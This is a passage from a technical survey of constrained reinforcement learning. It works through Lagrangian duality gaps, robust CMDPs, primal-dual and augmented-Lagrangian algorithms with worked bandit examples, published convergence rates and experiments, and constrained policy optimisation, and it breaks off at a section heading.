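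An agent moves between a base $R_0$ and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must maximize its time at the base while spending at least a third of its time in each region. Written as a cost constraint, this means it can spend at most two thirds of its time outside each region. Times are undiscounted long-run averages. The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places, and the best possible return is 1/3.

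The Lagrangian turns this into an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$, minus the constant $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/3$.

- If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best to return to the base at every second step. The regions share the other half of its time, but they need two thirds.
- If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent does best to settle in that region for ever. It never sees the base again, so its return is 0.
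- If both equal 1, every step pays the same wherever the agent is, and all policies are optimal.

The dual function is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$. The gap is zero, as the theorem requires. The coin-tossing policy maximises the Lagrangian only at (1, 1), but every other policy also maximises it there, including one that never visits $R_2$, so finding the right policy still requires solving the original problem.

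Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by treating the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that maximises the Lagrangian for every value of $\lambda$ it may meet, which any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can do. Once deployed, it acts for an epoch of $T_0$ steps at the current multipliers and then updates each of them:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\Bigl\{0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,\bigl(\tfrac{1}{3} - \text{share of the epoch spent in } R_i\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

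A region the agent has neglected becomes more valuable until the agent goes there and stays. The multiplier tracks the time the agent still needs to spend in each region. In the run with epochs of 10 steps and $\eta = 0.5$, the agent alternated between never staying in $R_1$ and always staying there. Neither policy solves the problem, but over all epochs the agent spent a third of its time in $R_1$.

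This procedure provably satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability 1, and its expected average return falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards, and epochs that give unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. The constraint guarantee is stronger than the usual one for CMDPs because it holds for almost every run, not just on average over runs.

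In a larger test, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The agent had no other reward to maximise, so the test shows that the method can meet constraints but not how much return it gives up to meet them.

The remedy requires training over a range of multipliers instead of just one, and the agent has to keep measuring its constraints and updating the multipliers after deployment. The guarantee applies only to long-run averages, so an agent may neglect a region for a whole epoch and make up for it later. That would be unacceptable if the region needed a visit every hour.

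### Uncertain transitions

The proof that the duality gap is zero relies on return and cost being linear in a single occupancy measure. The highest cost reached during a run isn't linear in that measure, and *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that problems that limit this peak cost can have a nonzero gap even when the Slater condition holds.

The same difficulty arises when the designer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and wants guarantees for the worst case. A robust CMDP maximises the lowest return over all transition models in the range, subject to a limit on the highest cost over all of them. The worst model for the return may differ from the worst model for the cost, and both can depend on the policy. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the occupancy measures under worst-case models need not form a convex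 set. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) adds that the Lagrangian becomes computationally hard to maximise. The Lagrangian now combines two separate worst cases, so it is no longer the value of a single MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$.

The proof fails when the set is not convex, but there may still be no gap. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example with a gap in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. A process starts in state $s_0$, where each step earns 1. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it to $s_1$ with an uncertain probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Steps in $s_1$ earn nothing, and the process always returns to $s_0$ at the next step. The discount factor is 0.5, so the total discounted time is 2, and the worst-case discounted time in $s_1$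 must be at least some $\rho$.

Frequent moves are bad for the return, so the worst case for the return is a moving probability of 0.75. For the time in $s_1$ it is 0.25. If the policy chooses the second action with probability $q$, the two worst-case values are

$$V_0 = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875\,q}, \qquad V_1 = \frac{0.125\,q}{0.5 + 0.0625\,q}.$$

The paper sets $\rho=1$ and reports a duality gap of 21/22. This number can't be right, because $V_1$ is at most 2/9 (at $q=1$), so no policy satisfies the constraint. The reported figures also put the constrained optimum above the dual bound, which is impossible.

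However, the example uses $\rho = 0.1$, so the constraint requires $q \ge 8/19$, and the best worst-case return is $19/11 \approx 1.727$. The dual function has its minimum, 1.755, at $\lambda \approx 2.45$. The gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027, even though the Slater condition holds. This is only 1.6% of the return, but it is positive, so Ma and colleagues' theorem still holds. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, the pairs $(V_1, V_0)$ now trace a curve that lies below the straight line between its ends. The dual bound is on that line, above the best policy's point on the curve.

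Ma and colleagues take the gap as a reason to design an algorithm without multipliers, though they note that methods with multipliers may still converge.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) removes the gap by changing the set of policies. The controller draws one deterministic policy at random before the start and follows it throughout. The paper defines the worst-case value of this mixture as the average of its members' worst-case values. Return and cost are then linear in the mixing weights, so the achievable pairs are convex again. In the example with $\rho=0.1$, a mixture that always takes the second action with probability 0.45 and never takes it with probability 0.55 satisfies the constraint exactly. Its worst-case return is 1.755, which equals the dual bound.

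In an ordinary CMDP this mixture would have no advantage, because some policy that randomises at every step has the same occupancy measure. When the transitions are uncertain, the matching policy depends on the true moving probability, which the controller doesn't know. Ma and colleagues object that drawing a policy once at the start redefines the problem. The objection matters for a single robot, because in 55% of runs it would never try to reach $s_1$.

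## Primal-dual algorithms and the quality of their final policy

Minimising the dual function exactly takes a complete MDP solution for every multiplier that the search tries. Primal-dual methods avoid most of this work by improving the policy only slightly before they change the multiplier again. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy, which gives its return, its cost and the value of each action.
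2. Improve the policy a little on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the policy's cost exceeds $d$. Otherwise lower it, but never below 0.

Any policy-improvement routine from ordinary reinforcement learning can do the second step, and the third takes one line of code. But the loop's final policy can be far from the constrained optimum, even if the average over all iterations is close to it.

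### Natural policy gradient primal-dual

Ding and colleagues introduced natural policy gradient primal-dual (NPG-PD) in 2020, and later papers mostly use it as the method to improve on. It relies on advantages. The advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the policy, compared with following the policy throughout. $A_c(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. When the policy is a table of probabilities, iteration $t$ computes

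$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl[A_r(s,a) - \lambda_t A_c(s,a)\bigr]\right),$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl[\lambda_t + \eta_2\,(V_c(\pi_t) - d)\bigr].$$

The sign $\propto$ means the probabilities in each state are rescaled to add up to 1. The operator $\Pi$ clips the multiplier to the range from 0 to $2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the Slater constant. The update raises the probability of actions that are better than average under the current multiplier and lowers the probability of worse ones.

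The word "natural" refers to how the method scales its steps. An ordinary policy gradient scales each state's update by how often the policy visits that state, so it hardly changes the policy in rarely visited states. The natural gradient divides this factor out, so visit frequencies do not appear in the update.

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, $\eta_1 = 2\ln|A|$ and $\eta_2 = 2(1-\gamma)/\sqrt T$, Ding and colleagues prove that after $T$ iterations

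$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(V_r^* - V_r(\pi_t)\bigr) \le \frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}, \qquad \left[\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(V_c(\pi_t) - d\bigr)\right]_+ \le \frac{2/\zeta + 4\zeta}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

Neither bound depends on the number of states. The corresponding result for the ordinary policy gradient is much weaker. Its error bound shrinks only as $1/T^{1/4}$ and grows with the number of states and actions, and it holds only if the initial policy's expected reward is already at least the constrained optimum.

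The constants in the better bound are still large. With $\gamma=0.9$, it takes 49 million iterations with exact values to guarantee an average optimality gap of 0.1, on returns of up to 10. If the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated runs, the number of runs grows as $1/\epsilon^4$.

The square brackets with a plus sign replace a negative value with zero. They apply to the whole average, so iterations with a low cost can offset iterations with a high cost.

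### Why the iterates go round in circles

Lu and colleagues demonstrate the consequence on a two-armed bandit, a decision problem with a single state and two actions called arms. In terms of costs, arm 1 earns 1 and costs 1, arm 2 earns and costs nothing, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.3. If $p$ is the probability of arm 1, both return and cost equal $p$, so the best policy has $p=0.3$. The Lagrangian is

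$$L(p,\lambda) = p(1-\lambda) + 0.3\lambda.$$

The Lagrangian has a saddle point at $p=0.3$, $\lambda=1$, where changing $p$ alone cannot raise it and changing $\lambda$ alone cannot lower it. For any other value of $\lambda$, the best policy picks one arm every time.

Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD for 1,000 iterations with $\eta_1 = 2\ln 2$ and $\eta_2 = 2/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.063$. With these step sizes, each policy update multiplies the odds of arm 1, $p/(1-p)$, by $4^{1-\lambda}$, and each multiplier update adds $0.063\,(p-0.3)$. Starting from $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0$, the updates give:

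| Iteration | $p$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 48 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| 49 | 0.28 | 2.09 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 2.08 |
| 108 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 161 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 168 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The multiplier $\lambda$ reaches the right value after 24 iterations, but by then the policy picks arm 1 almost every time. The cost is far above the limit, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until $p$ falls below 0.3, by which point $\lambda$ is more than twice the right value. The policy then stops picking arm 1, and $\lambda$ needs more than a hundred iterations to fall back to 0. At iteration 168, the algorithm is almost exactly where it began.

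Smaller steps do not help. As both step sizes shrink in a fixed proportion, the path approaches a closed loop on which

$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(0.3 \,\|\, p)}{\eta_1} + \frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{2\eta_2}$$

stays constant. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By this measure, the algorithm never gets any closer to the solution than it was at the start. Finite steps even push it slightly outwards, until $\lambda$ hits its floor of 0.

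### Mixture policies

The average of $p$ over one cycle is about 0.29, so the guarantee for the average holds comfortably. An engineer can deploy this average as a mixture policy, which draws one of the $T$ stored policies uniformly at random and follows it. Its expected return and cost are the averages over all iterations, so the bounds for NPG-PD apply to it.

But the limit holds only on average over the draw. In the bandit, about 48 of the 168 policies in a cycle favour arm 1, and most of those pick it almost every time. The draw therefore has roughly a 29% chance of producing a policy whose cost exceeds the limit, usually by a factor of more than three. An operator who redraws before each of many runs will still have an average cost of about 0.29, but one who draws once and keeps the policy may exceed the limit indefinitely. The mixture also requires storing every policy, so a neural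 network trained over 1,000 iterations needs 1,000 copies of its weights.

Averaging the stored probabilities into a single policy works for the bandit but not in general, because return and cost usually aren't linear in the probabilities. The averaged policy can even exceed a cost limit that the mixture meets. If the cost came from resting the machine rather than running it, an equal mixture of always running and always resting would cost 2.63, but the averaged policy, which runs the machine with probability one half, would cost 3.45.

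In practice, most people deploy the last policy and hope that the oscillation is small. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) stresses that policies that exceed the cost limit and policies that stay below it really do offset each other in these algorithms, and that this is not an artefact of loose proofs. This matters even more when the algorithm has to respect the limit while it learns. Practitioners need an algorithm whose last iterate is close to optimal.

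### Two kinds of regularisation

One remedy is to add terms to the Lagrangian that act like friction on the cycle:

$$L_{\tau,\mu}(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(V_c(\pi)-d) + \tau H(\pi) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2.$$

$H(\pi)$ is the expected discounted entropy of the policy's action choices, so $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The last term penalises large multipliers because the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to make the whole expression small.

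Entropy regularisation removes the tie at the optimal multiplier. In the bandit, the best policy for a given $\lambda$ becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which changes smoothly instead of jumping from 1 to 0. With $\tau=0.01$, it is 0.99 at $\lambda=0.954$ and 0.01 at $\lambda=1.046$. At $\lambda\approx1.008$ the unique best policy is $p=0.3$.

The bonus can lower the return by up to $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, so $\tau$ has to be small. But a small $\tau$ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. Near the solution with $\tau=0.01$, an error of 0.001 in $\lambda$ changes $p$ by about 0.02. Much of the difference between the convergence rates below comes from how the algorithms handle this sensitivity.

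The penalty on the multiplier has a cost of its own. For a fixed policy, the penalised Lagrangian is lowest at

$$\lambda = \frac{\max(V_c(\pi)-d,\,0)}{\mu},$$

a formula that Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give for several limits at once. The multiplier can be positive only if the policy exceeds its limit. In the bandit without an entropy bonus, a randomised policy is optimal only at $\lambda=1$, so the formula requires $p-0.3=\mu$. The solution moves from $p=0.3$ to $p=0.3+\mu$.

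More generally, the penalty leaves a constraint violation of $\mu$ times the multiplier. A smaller $\mu$ reduces the violation but also weakens the friction. Another option is to run the algorithm with a slightly lower limit, such as $0.3-\mu$ for the bandit.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses both terms, with $\mu=\tau$, in an algorithm called RPG-PD (regularised policy gradient primal-dual). Like NPG-PD, RPG-PD updates the policy and the multiplier once per iteration. It also keeps the probability of every action above a small floor, because the entropy term contains the logarithm of that probability.

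Their proof uses a distance to the regularised saddle point that combines a KL divergence between policies with the squared error of the multiplier. The same kind of distance stays constant when NPG-PD circles in the bandit. In RPG-PD it is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\tau}$ at each iteration, until it reaches a level proportional to $\eta/\tau$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To get a final policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in both return and cost, they set $\tau$ proportional to $\epsilon^2$ and $\eta$ proportional to $\epsilon^4$. This takes about $1/(\eta\tau)$ iterations, or $1/\epsilon^6$ up to logarithmic factors, while the average of NPG-PD needs only $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, RPG-PD needs a million iterations and the average of NPG-PD needs a hundred.

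Montenegro and colleagues penalise only the multiplier. Their algorithm handles continuous actions and several limits, and under further assumptions its guarantee still holds when the engineer switches off the policy's randomness after training. The guarantee is then relative to the best deterministic policy, which earns 1.05 instead of 5.53 for the machine. The approach therefore suits problems such as motor control, where an intermediate speed can replace random switching between fast and slow.

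### Optimistic updates

An optimistic algorithm extrapolates by updating the policy as if the multiplier had already repeated its latest change. In a simple version for the bandit, the policy update uses $2\lambda_t-\lambda_{t-1}$ in place of $\lambda_t$, and the multiplier update uses $2p_t-p_{t-1}$ in place of $p_t$.

The multiplier's latest change is approximately $\eta_2(p-0.3)$. Extrapolation therefore subtracts an extra $\eta_1\eta_2(p-0.3)$ from the logarithm of the odds, which pushes $p$ towards 0.3. This extra term is zero at the solution, so unlike the penalty on the multiplier, it slows the cycle without changing where the algorithm ends up.

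Ding, Wei and colleagues apply this idea in OPG-PD (optimistic policy gradient primal-dual). They prove that its last iterate converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, so the number of iterations needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows only as $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues object that the constants in the bound may be arbitrarily large.

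ReLOAD (reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent) makes optimistic updates to occupancy measures. Its theory guarantees convergence of the last iterate but gives no rate.

### Augmented Lagrangians

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in May, five months before their paper with the bandit, take a method from classical optimisation. It adds a quadratic penalty on the excess cost $e=V_c(\pi)-d$. Unless the cost is well below the limit, the augmented Lagrangian is

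$$L^\beta(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda e - \frac{\beta}{2}e^2.$$

Once $e$ is below $-\lambda/\beta$, lowering a policy's cost further does not change the expression. Each round of the method finds a policy that nearly maximises $L^\beta$ for the current multiplier, then adds $\tfrac{\beta}{2}e$ to the multiplier, or halves the multiplier if $e$ is below $-\lambda/\beta$.

In the bandit, the maximum is at $p = 0.3 + (1-\lambda)/\beta$. With $\beta=10$, the rounds go as follows:

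| Round | $\lambda$ at the start | $p$ | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.3002 | 0.0002 |

The excess halves in every round, and nothing oscillates. The first round gives the same policy as a penalty of $\mu=1/\beta$ on the multiplier. That penalty would leave the excess at 0.1 permanently, but the augmented Lagrangian removes the excess by adjusting $\lambda$, so $\beta$ need not be very large.

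The maximisation is the difficult step. The gradient of $L^\beta$ is the gradient of an ordinary MDP that penalises cost with weight $\lambda+\beta e$, or 0 if that is negative. This weight changes as soon as the policy's cost does, much like the proportional term in PID control of the multiplier, a technique common in robot benchmarks. But standard MDP theory assumes that the reward stays fixed while the policy improves, so Lu and colleagues had to prove separately that their inner solver finds the maximum. The solver, projected Q-ascent, adds a multiple of the action values to the policy's action probabilities and projects the result back onto valid probabilities.

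The method needs a number of rounds $T$ proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Round $t$ must be solved to within an error of about $1/t^2$, which takes about $t^2$ inner steps. The total number of inner steps is therefore proportional to $T^3$, or $1/\epsilon^6$. The bound also worsens quickly when some states are unlikely starting points, which the paper names as a main limitation.

### Solving an inner problem for each multiplier

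Dual descent goes back to minimising the dual function, this time with an entropy bonus that makes the function smooth. Lu and colleagues describe the procedure in their October paper:

1. For the current $\lambda$, run $K$ steps of entropy-regularised natural policy gradient on the reward $r-\lambda c$.
2. Measure the cost of the resulting policy.
3. Multiply $\lambda$ by $1-\beta\mu$, add $\beta(V_c-d)$, and clip the result to a bounded range. Here $\beta$ is the multiplier's step size, not the penalty of the augmented Lagrangian.
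4. After $T$ rounds, run $J$ further policy steps at the final multiplier and return that policy.

Step 4 gives a single deployable policy because the entropy bonus makes the best policy for each multiplier unique. The policy steps converge geometrically to that best policy, so $K$ and $J$ need to grow only as $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

Without the penalty $\mu$, this takes about $1/\epsilon^4$ policy steps in total. With $\tau$ and $\mu$ both proportional to $\epsilon$, it takes $1/\epsilon^2$, because the smoothness of the dual function limits $\beta$ to roughly $\epsilon$ and each round shrinks the multiplier's error by a fraction of about $\beta\mu$, or about $\epsilon^2$. Earlier dual-descent methods reached the same rate with Nesterov acceleration, a more elaborate scheme that builds momentum across updates.

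Setting $K=1$ turns dual descent into a single-loop primal-dual method. The policy never quite reaches the best response to the current multiplier, but it can stay close if the multiplier moves slowly. A rough argument, ignoring constants, gives the number of iterations needed when $\tau=\mu=\epsilon$. The policy's lag causes an error of about $\beta/\tau$ in the measured cost. These errors accumulate in the multiplier, but the penalty $\mu$ makes them decay gradually, so the multiplier is off by about $\beta/(\tau\mu)$. The resulting error in the policy is larger by another factor of $1/\tau$, or about $\beta/\epsilon^3$ in total. Keeping it below $\epsilon$ requires $\beta$ of about $\epsilon^4$. The number of iterations is about $1/(\beta\mu)$, so it grows as $1/\epsilon^5$.

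A good initial policy improves this to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. When the policy is close to its target, each policy step roughly squares the remaining error instead of shrinking it by a constant factor, so the lag falls from $\beta/\tau$ to its square and $\beta$ can be about $\epsilon^{2.5}$. With $K$ policy steps per round, the exponent is $2+3/2^K$, which is 2.75 for $K=2$ and approaches 2 as $K$ grows. Squaring reduces the error only if the logarithm of every action probability is already within about $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ of its target. At $\gamma=0.9$, that means every probability must be within about 11% of its target. A warm-up phase of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps achieves this.

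In the bandit experiment, Lu and colleagues ran the single-loop version with $\beta=\tau=\mu=0.01$. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the multiplier rises by about 0.007 per iteration, and the policy favours arm 1 for more than 140 iterations, as in NPG-PD. The policy then settles within a few dozen iterations. They report that the optimality gap and the violation both converge to zero, but with these settings the algorithm stops at $p\approx0.310$, which leaves a violation of 0.01.

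The bandit is also too simple to test the argument about lag. With the step size used, a policy step sets the action probabilities in proportion to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the regularised value of each action. In a problem with one state, this is the exact best response, so $K=1$ solves the inner problem.

### Comparing the rates

The following table shows how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows for tabular problems, according to the October paper. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

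| Method | Evaluations for error $\epsilon$ | Nested loops | Limits | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD | $1/\epsilon^6$ | no | one | coverage, probabilities kept above a floor |
| OPG-PD | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | no | one | coverage, constants may be unbounded |
| ReLOAD | no rate given | no | several | none |
| NPG-NRL (Müller and colleagues) | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | no | several | finite horizon |
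| Augmented Lagrangian | $1/\epsilon^6$ | yes | several | coverage |
| Accelerated dual descent | $1/\epsilon^2$ | yes | several | coverage |
| Dual descent with multiplier penalty | $1/\epsilon^2$ | yes | several | Slater condition only |
| Single-loop version | $1/\epsilon^5$ | no | several | Slater condition only |
| Single-loop version, warm start | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | no | several | Slater condition only |

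"Coverage" means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The machine example violates this because the machine always starts in "ready", as does a robot that always starts from its charging station. A guarantee that doesn't require coverage therefore applies to many more problems. This is a stronger argument for the new methods than their exponents, since two of the older methods that assume coverage already match or beat them on rate.

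Ding, Wei and colleagues would dispute the table's entry for RPG-PD. They say it doesn't need an exploratory starting distribution, and their result assumes only that a strictly feasible policy exists. They also say their theory extends readily to several limits, although they write it out for one. Lu and colleagues, in the May paper, cite Müller and colleagues for the view that the guarantee covers only one limit. If RPG-PD doesn't need coverage, the improvement over it is the reduction from $1/\epsilon^6$ to $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ and the removal of the floor on probabilities.

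All these counts assume exact knowledge of each policy's return and cost. Someone who knows these for a small table can usually solve the linear programme directly. Lu and colleagues make this point against ReLOAD, whose updates they consider to require more computation than solving the linear programme. The tabular theorems are useful mainly as a guide to algorithms for problems too large for a table.

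For such problems, the policy computes its probabilities from features of states and actions, and the guarantees require these features to approximate the action values very closely. The warm-started single-loop method keeps its $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate if some linear combination of the features always matches the action values to within about $\epsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 for $\epsilon=0.1$. For the augmented Lagrangian, the match must be within about $\epsilon^{16}$.

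The two exponents are not directly comparable, since the May paper measures misfit by the cross-entropy between the desired and the achievable policy. The paper's requirement on this loss can't hold as written for a randomised policy, because the cross-entropy is positive even when the fit is perfect. The proof presumably needs the KL divergence, which is zero in that case.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) covers a broader class of policies and counts samples instead of exact evaluations. Its algorithm needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ samples if the class can represent every policy. Lu and colleagues point out that this result covers only one constraint and relies on a non-degeneracy assumption that fails for log-linear policies, the standard way to turn linear features into probabilities.

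### The cliff-world and deep-sea experiments

The October paper compares six last-iterate methods on two small grids, both taken from the May paper. The first, constrained cliff world, has 21 states and four actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It must also collect a minimum total of a "constraint reward", which is 0 in the chasm and at the goal and 1 everywhere else. Equivalently, the chasm and the goal each have a cost of 1, and the total cost is limited. The limit therefore restricts how often the agent may collect the reward as well as how often it may fall, so return and cost conflict directly.

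The second, constrained deep-sea treasure, has 25 states and two actions. The agent sinks one row per step and must keep moving right to reach a treasure worth 1. Two cells contain landmines, where the constraint reward is 0 instead of 1. The discount factor is 0.9 and the discounted constraint reward must total at least 9.99 out of a possible 10, so the expected discounted number of landmine hits can be at most 0.01.

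That limit is very tight. The Slater constant can't exceed 0.01, so the theoretical range for the multiplier extends to at least 2,000. The starting state is drawn uniformly, so the agent starts on a landmine in 8% of runs. If that counted as a hit, no policy could meet the limit, so the cost presumably applies only to moves onto a mine.

Each method had a budget of about 1,000 policy updates:

| Method | Schedule | Settings tried |
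|---|---|---|
| Single-loop dual descent | 50 warm-up, 950 main and 50 final steps | 4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 10 rounds of 100 steps | 3 |
| RPG-PD | 1,000 steps | 75 |
| NPG-NRL | 1,000 steps | 75 |
| ReLOAD | 1,000 steps | 25 |
| Accelerated dual descent | 100 rounds of 10 steps | 16 |

Lu and colleagues considered only settings whose final policy exceeded the limit by at most 0.001, and for each method they kept the one with the smallest final optimality gap. They report that their single-loop method converged fastest towards zero gap and zero violation, without oscillating.

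The May paper, which proposes the augmented Lagrangian method, makes a similar comparison on cliff world. The augmented Lagrangian, RPG-PD and accelerated dual descent all approached the optimum without visible oscillation. ReLOAD also reached it after rapid early swings, but NPG-NRL did not. In a separate run on the same grid, the iterates of NPG-PD oscillated much as they do in the bandit. The regularised methods' shared advantage over NPG-PD is more certain than their ranking, since each paper finds that its own method performs best or nearly best.

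Most competing methods were tuned more extensively than the new method, with up to 75 settings tried against 4. But the new method's entropy bonus and multiplier penalty were fixed in advance at 0.0001, while the smallest entropy bonus tried for accelerated dual descent was 0.001. A larger bonus pulls the final policy further from the true optimum, so part of the difference between these two methods may come from the settings tried.

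The experiments are also a weak test of the theorems. With a penalty of 0.0001 and a multiplier step of 0.1, the largest on the grid, the proof's contraction factor after 950 iterations is $e^{-0.00475}\approx0.995$, so the theory guarantees almost no progress at these settings. The algorithm converged anyway, which is encouraging for practice but means that the curves don't confirm the $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ rate.

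The experiments also don't test whether the new method works without coverage. The uniform starting distribution gives every state a probability of 1/21 or 1/25, depending on the grid, so both grids satisfy the coverage assumption that the new theory removes. A test would start every run from one corner of the grid and check whether the older methods fail.

Lu and colleagues also tested log-linear policies on cliff world, using 60 features in place of the 84 state-action pairs. Their augmented Lagrangian method converged reliably to the optimum, while ReLOAD and the log-linear version of RPG-PD performed poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, a popular deep-learning method that adjusts a multiplier alongside the policy, did about as well as the augmented Lagrangian method, though it has no convergence guarantee.

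## Methods that constrain each policy update

In a primal-dual method, the multiplier changes only a little at each iteration, so it reflects costs from many iterations ago. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. Other methods base each update only on the current policy's cost. Some still use a multiplier but compute it from scratch at each update.

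### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced for neural-network policies, builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). TRPO allows only small changes to the policy, within a "trust region" where data from the current policy still predict the new one well. CPO adds the cost limit to this local problem. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward advantage subject to

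$$V_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\bigr] \le \delta.$$

The first condition applies to the new policy's cost, as predicted from the states that the old policy visits. The second keeps the average KL divergence between the two policies below $\delta$.

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so CPO approximates it. The inputs are an initial policy, the limit $d$ and the radius $\delta$. With one limit, each iteration goes as follows:

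1. Run the current policy. From the samples, estimate its cost, the gradient $g$ of the return, the gradient $b$ of the cost, and the matrix $H$ that describes how the KL divergence grows with a change in the parameters.
2. Find the parameter change $x$ that maximises $g^\top x$ subject to $V_c(\pi_k)-d+b^\top x\le 0$ and $\tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta$.
3. If no $x$ satisfies both conditions, ignore the reward and take the recovery step $x=-\sqrt{2\delta/(b^\top H^{-1}b)}\;H^{-1}b$, which spends the whole trust region on lowering the cost.
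4. Shrink $x$ until the sample estimates satisfy the original conditions, then update the policy.

The output is the last policy. The second step has a dual problem with one variable per limit and one for the trust region, so solving it takes little computation even if the network has thousands of parameters.

Suppose CPO is applied to the machine with a limit of 5, starting from a policy that runs it with probability 0.5, with $\delta=0.01$ and exact values. The next three updates change the probability to 0.585, 0.659 and 0.655, the last of which is the optimum to three decimals. The costs of the four policies, including the first, are 3.45, 4.26, 5.04 and 5.00. The second update slightly exceeds the limit because CPO predicts the cost from how often the old policy visits each state. A machine that rests less also spends less time cooling, so it is ready to run more often than CPO predicts.

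Achiam and colleagues bound this overshoot:

$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For the second update above, the bound allows a cost of 6.3, compared with an actual cost of 5.04. It gets much worse over long horizons. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, but a process that costs at most 1 per step can't cost more than 100 in total. The guarantee is then empty unless $\delta$ is far smaller.

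*Constrained Policy Optimization* states that its algorithm, CPO, inherits TRPO's bound on how much the return can fall in one update. But the proof assumes that keeping the current policy is an allowed update, which is false when that policy exceeds the constraint limit. The bound therefore doesn't cover the updates in which CPO gives up reward to get back within the limit.

Both bounds also assume exact advantages. The cost of a single run of the machine has a standard deviation of 1.4 near the optimum, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.14. If the target for CPO's measured cost is 5, the true cost will be above 5 about half the time. The check in the fourth step uses the same samples, so it can't detect this error. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that such errors force CPO to take recovery steps, which may not always work well in practice.

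Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin by constraining a larger cost, which includes a learned prediction of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This brought their simulated robots closer to the true limit. As *GUARD* (2023) describes it, projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first takes a reward step that ignores the limit, then projects the policy back onto the constraint set. Some new algorithms still start from CPO's local problem, such as the one in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

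### A separate condition in each state

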